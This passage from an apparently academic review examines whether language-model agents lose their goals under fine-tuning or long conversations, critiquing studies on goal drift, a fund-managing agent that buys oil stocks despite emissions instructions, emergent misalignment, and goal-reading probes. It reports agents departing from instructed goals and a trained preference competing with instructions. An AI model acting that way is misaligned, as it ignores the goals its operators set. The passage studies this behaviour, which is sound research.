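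This asymmetry suggests that the model has a trained preference for security that competes with its instructions. The study therefore comes closer than the fund experiments to showing a goal that does not come from the prompt. But the comments accumulated from task to task, so the conditions changed along with the behavior. The average over ten runs also cannot show whether each run switched abruptly. Removing the comments after the ninth task would have tested whether the new behavior continues without them.

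Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, looked for a restoring force directly. At each turn of short conversations, they measured how far a model's next-token probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which stood in for an ideal goal-following model. They then fitted

change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

and read a negative b as a pull toward an equilibrium at −a/b. For Llama-3.1-8B, this equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 when reminders restated the goal.

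A negative b is weak evidence of a restoring force. If the divergence at each turn were an independent random number with a mean of 20, lower values would usually follow high ones, and the fit would give b = −1 and an equilibrium of 20 even though no turn influenced the next. The reminders are more informative because they disturb the conversation. In some cases drift resumed after a reminder, which suggests that these models were returning to a level of partial neglect of the goal, not to the goal itself.

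None of these four studies varied a fine-tuning parameter or swept any setting in both directions, so they do not test whether an old target stops being an attractor at a critical value. Most of what they measured could happen in an agent whose attractors never change.

### Whether a model has one goal to lose

It may seem misplaced to ask whether a language model's goal bifurcated, because if the goal is in the prompt, fine-tuning has no single inner goal to destroy. The same weights can minimize emissions under one prompt and maximize profit under another, or play a tutor and then a villain. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that a coding model still gets its goal from the prompt, which supports this view. They also report that models of the size they studied do not robustly persist when something obstructs them.

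This objection defeats the broad claim that "the model's goal bifurcated" but not a narrower claim about the model in one fixed setup. A fixed prompt, set of tools and set of weights define one system, which can have an attractor that vanishes at a critical value of s. Similarly, a thermostat has a different target for each dial setting, but we can still ask whether it holds the temperature at a given setting.

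The developer of the fund agent could test how far the narrower claim extends by repeating the experiment with 20 unrelated tasks whose instructions all conflict with profit. If the critical scales were spread between 0.3 and 0.9, the agent would have lost 20 separate targets, each under its own conditions. If nearly all lay between 0.58 and 0.62, a shared cause would be more plausible. Results on emergent misalignment give reason to expect a spread, because the apparent threshold in that case depended strongly on the prompt.

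Internal measurements could help identify a shared cause. Sen Sharma and colleagues built a probe that translates the output of their goal heads into words. If that description changed from low emissions to profit at the critical scale, it would be evidence that the goal had changed. If it still mentioned low emissions while the agent bought oil stocks, the fault would more likely lie in how the model acts on its goal.

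The probe is not yet reliable enough to decide such a case. It correctly described the next programming task more than 90% of the time shortly before the model began writing it. But on 39 other tasks that required the model to infer a rule from examples, the probe identified the rule only 36% of the time. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the probe's descriptions differed visibly from those for the original model, but they did not always match the answers the fine-tuned model then gave.
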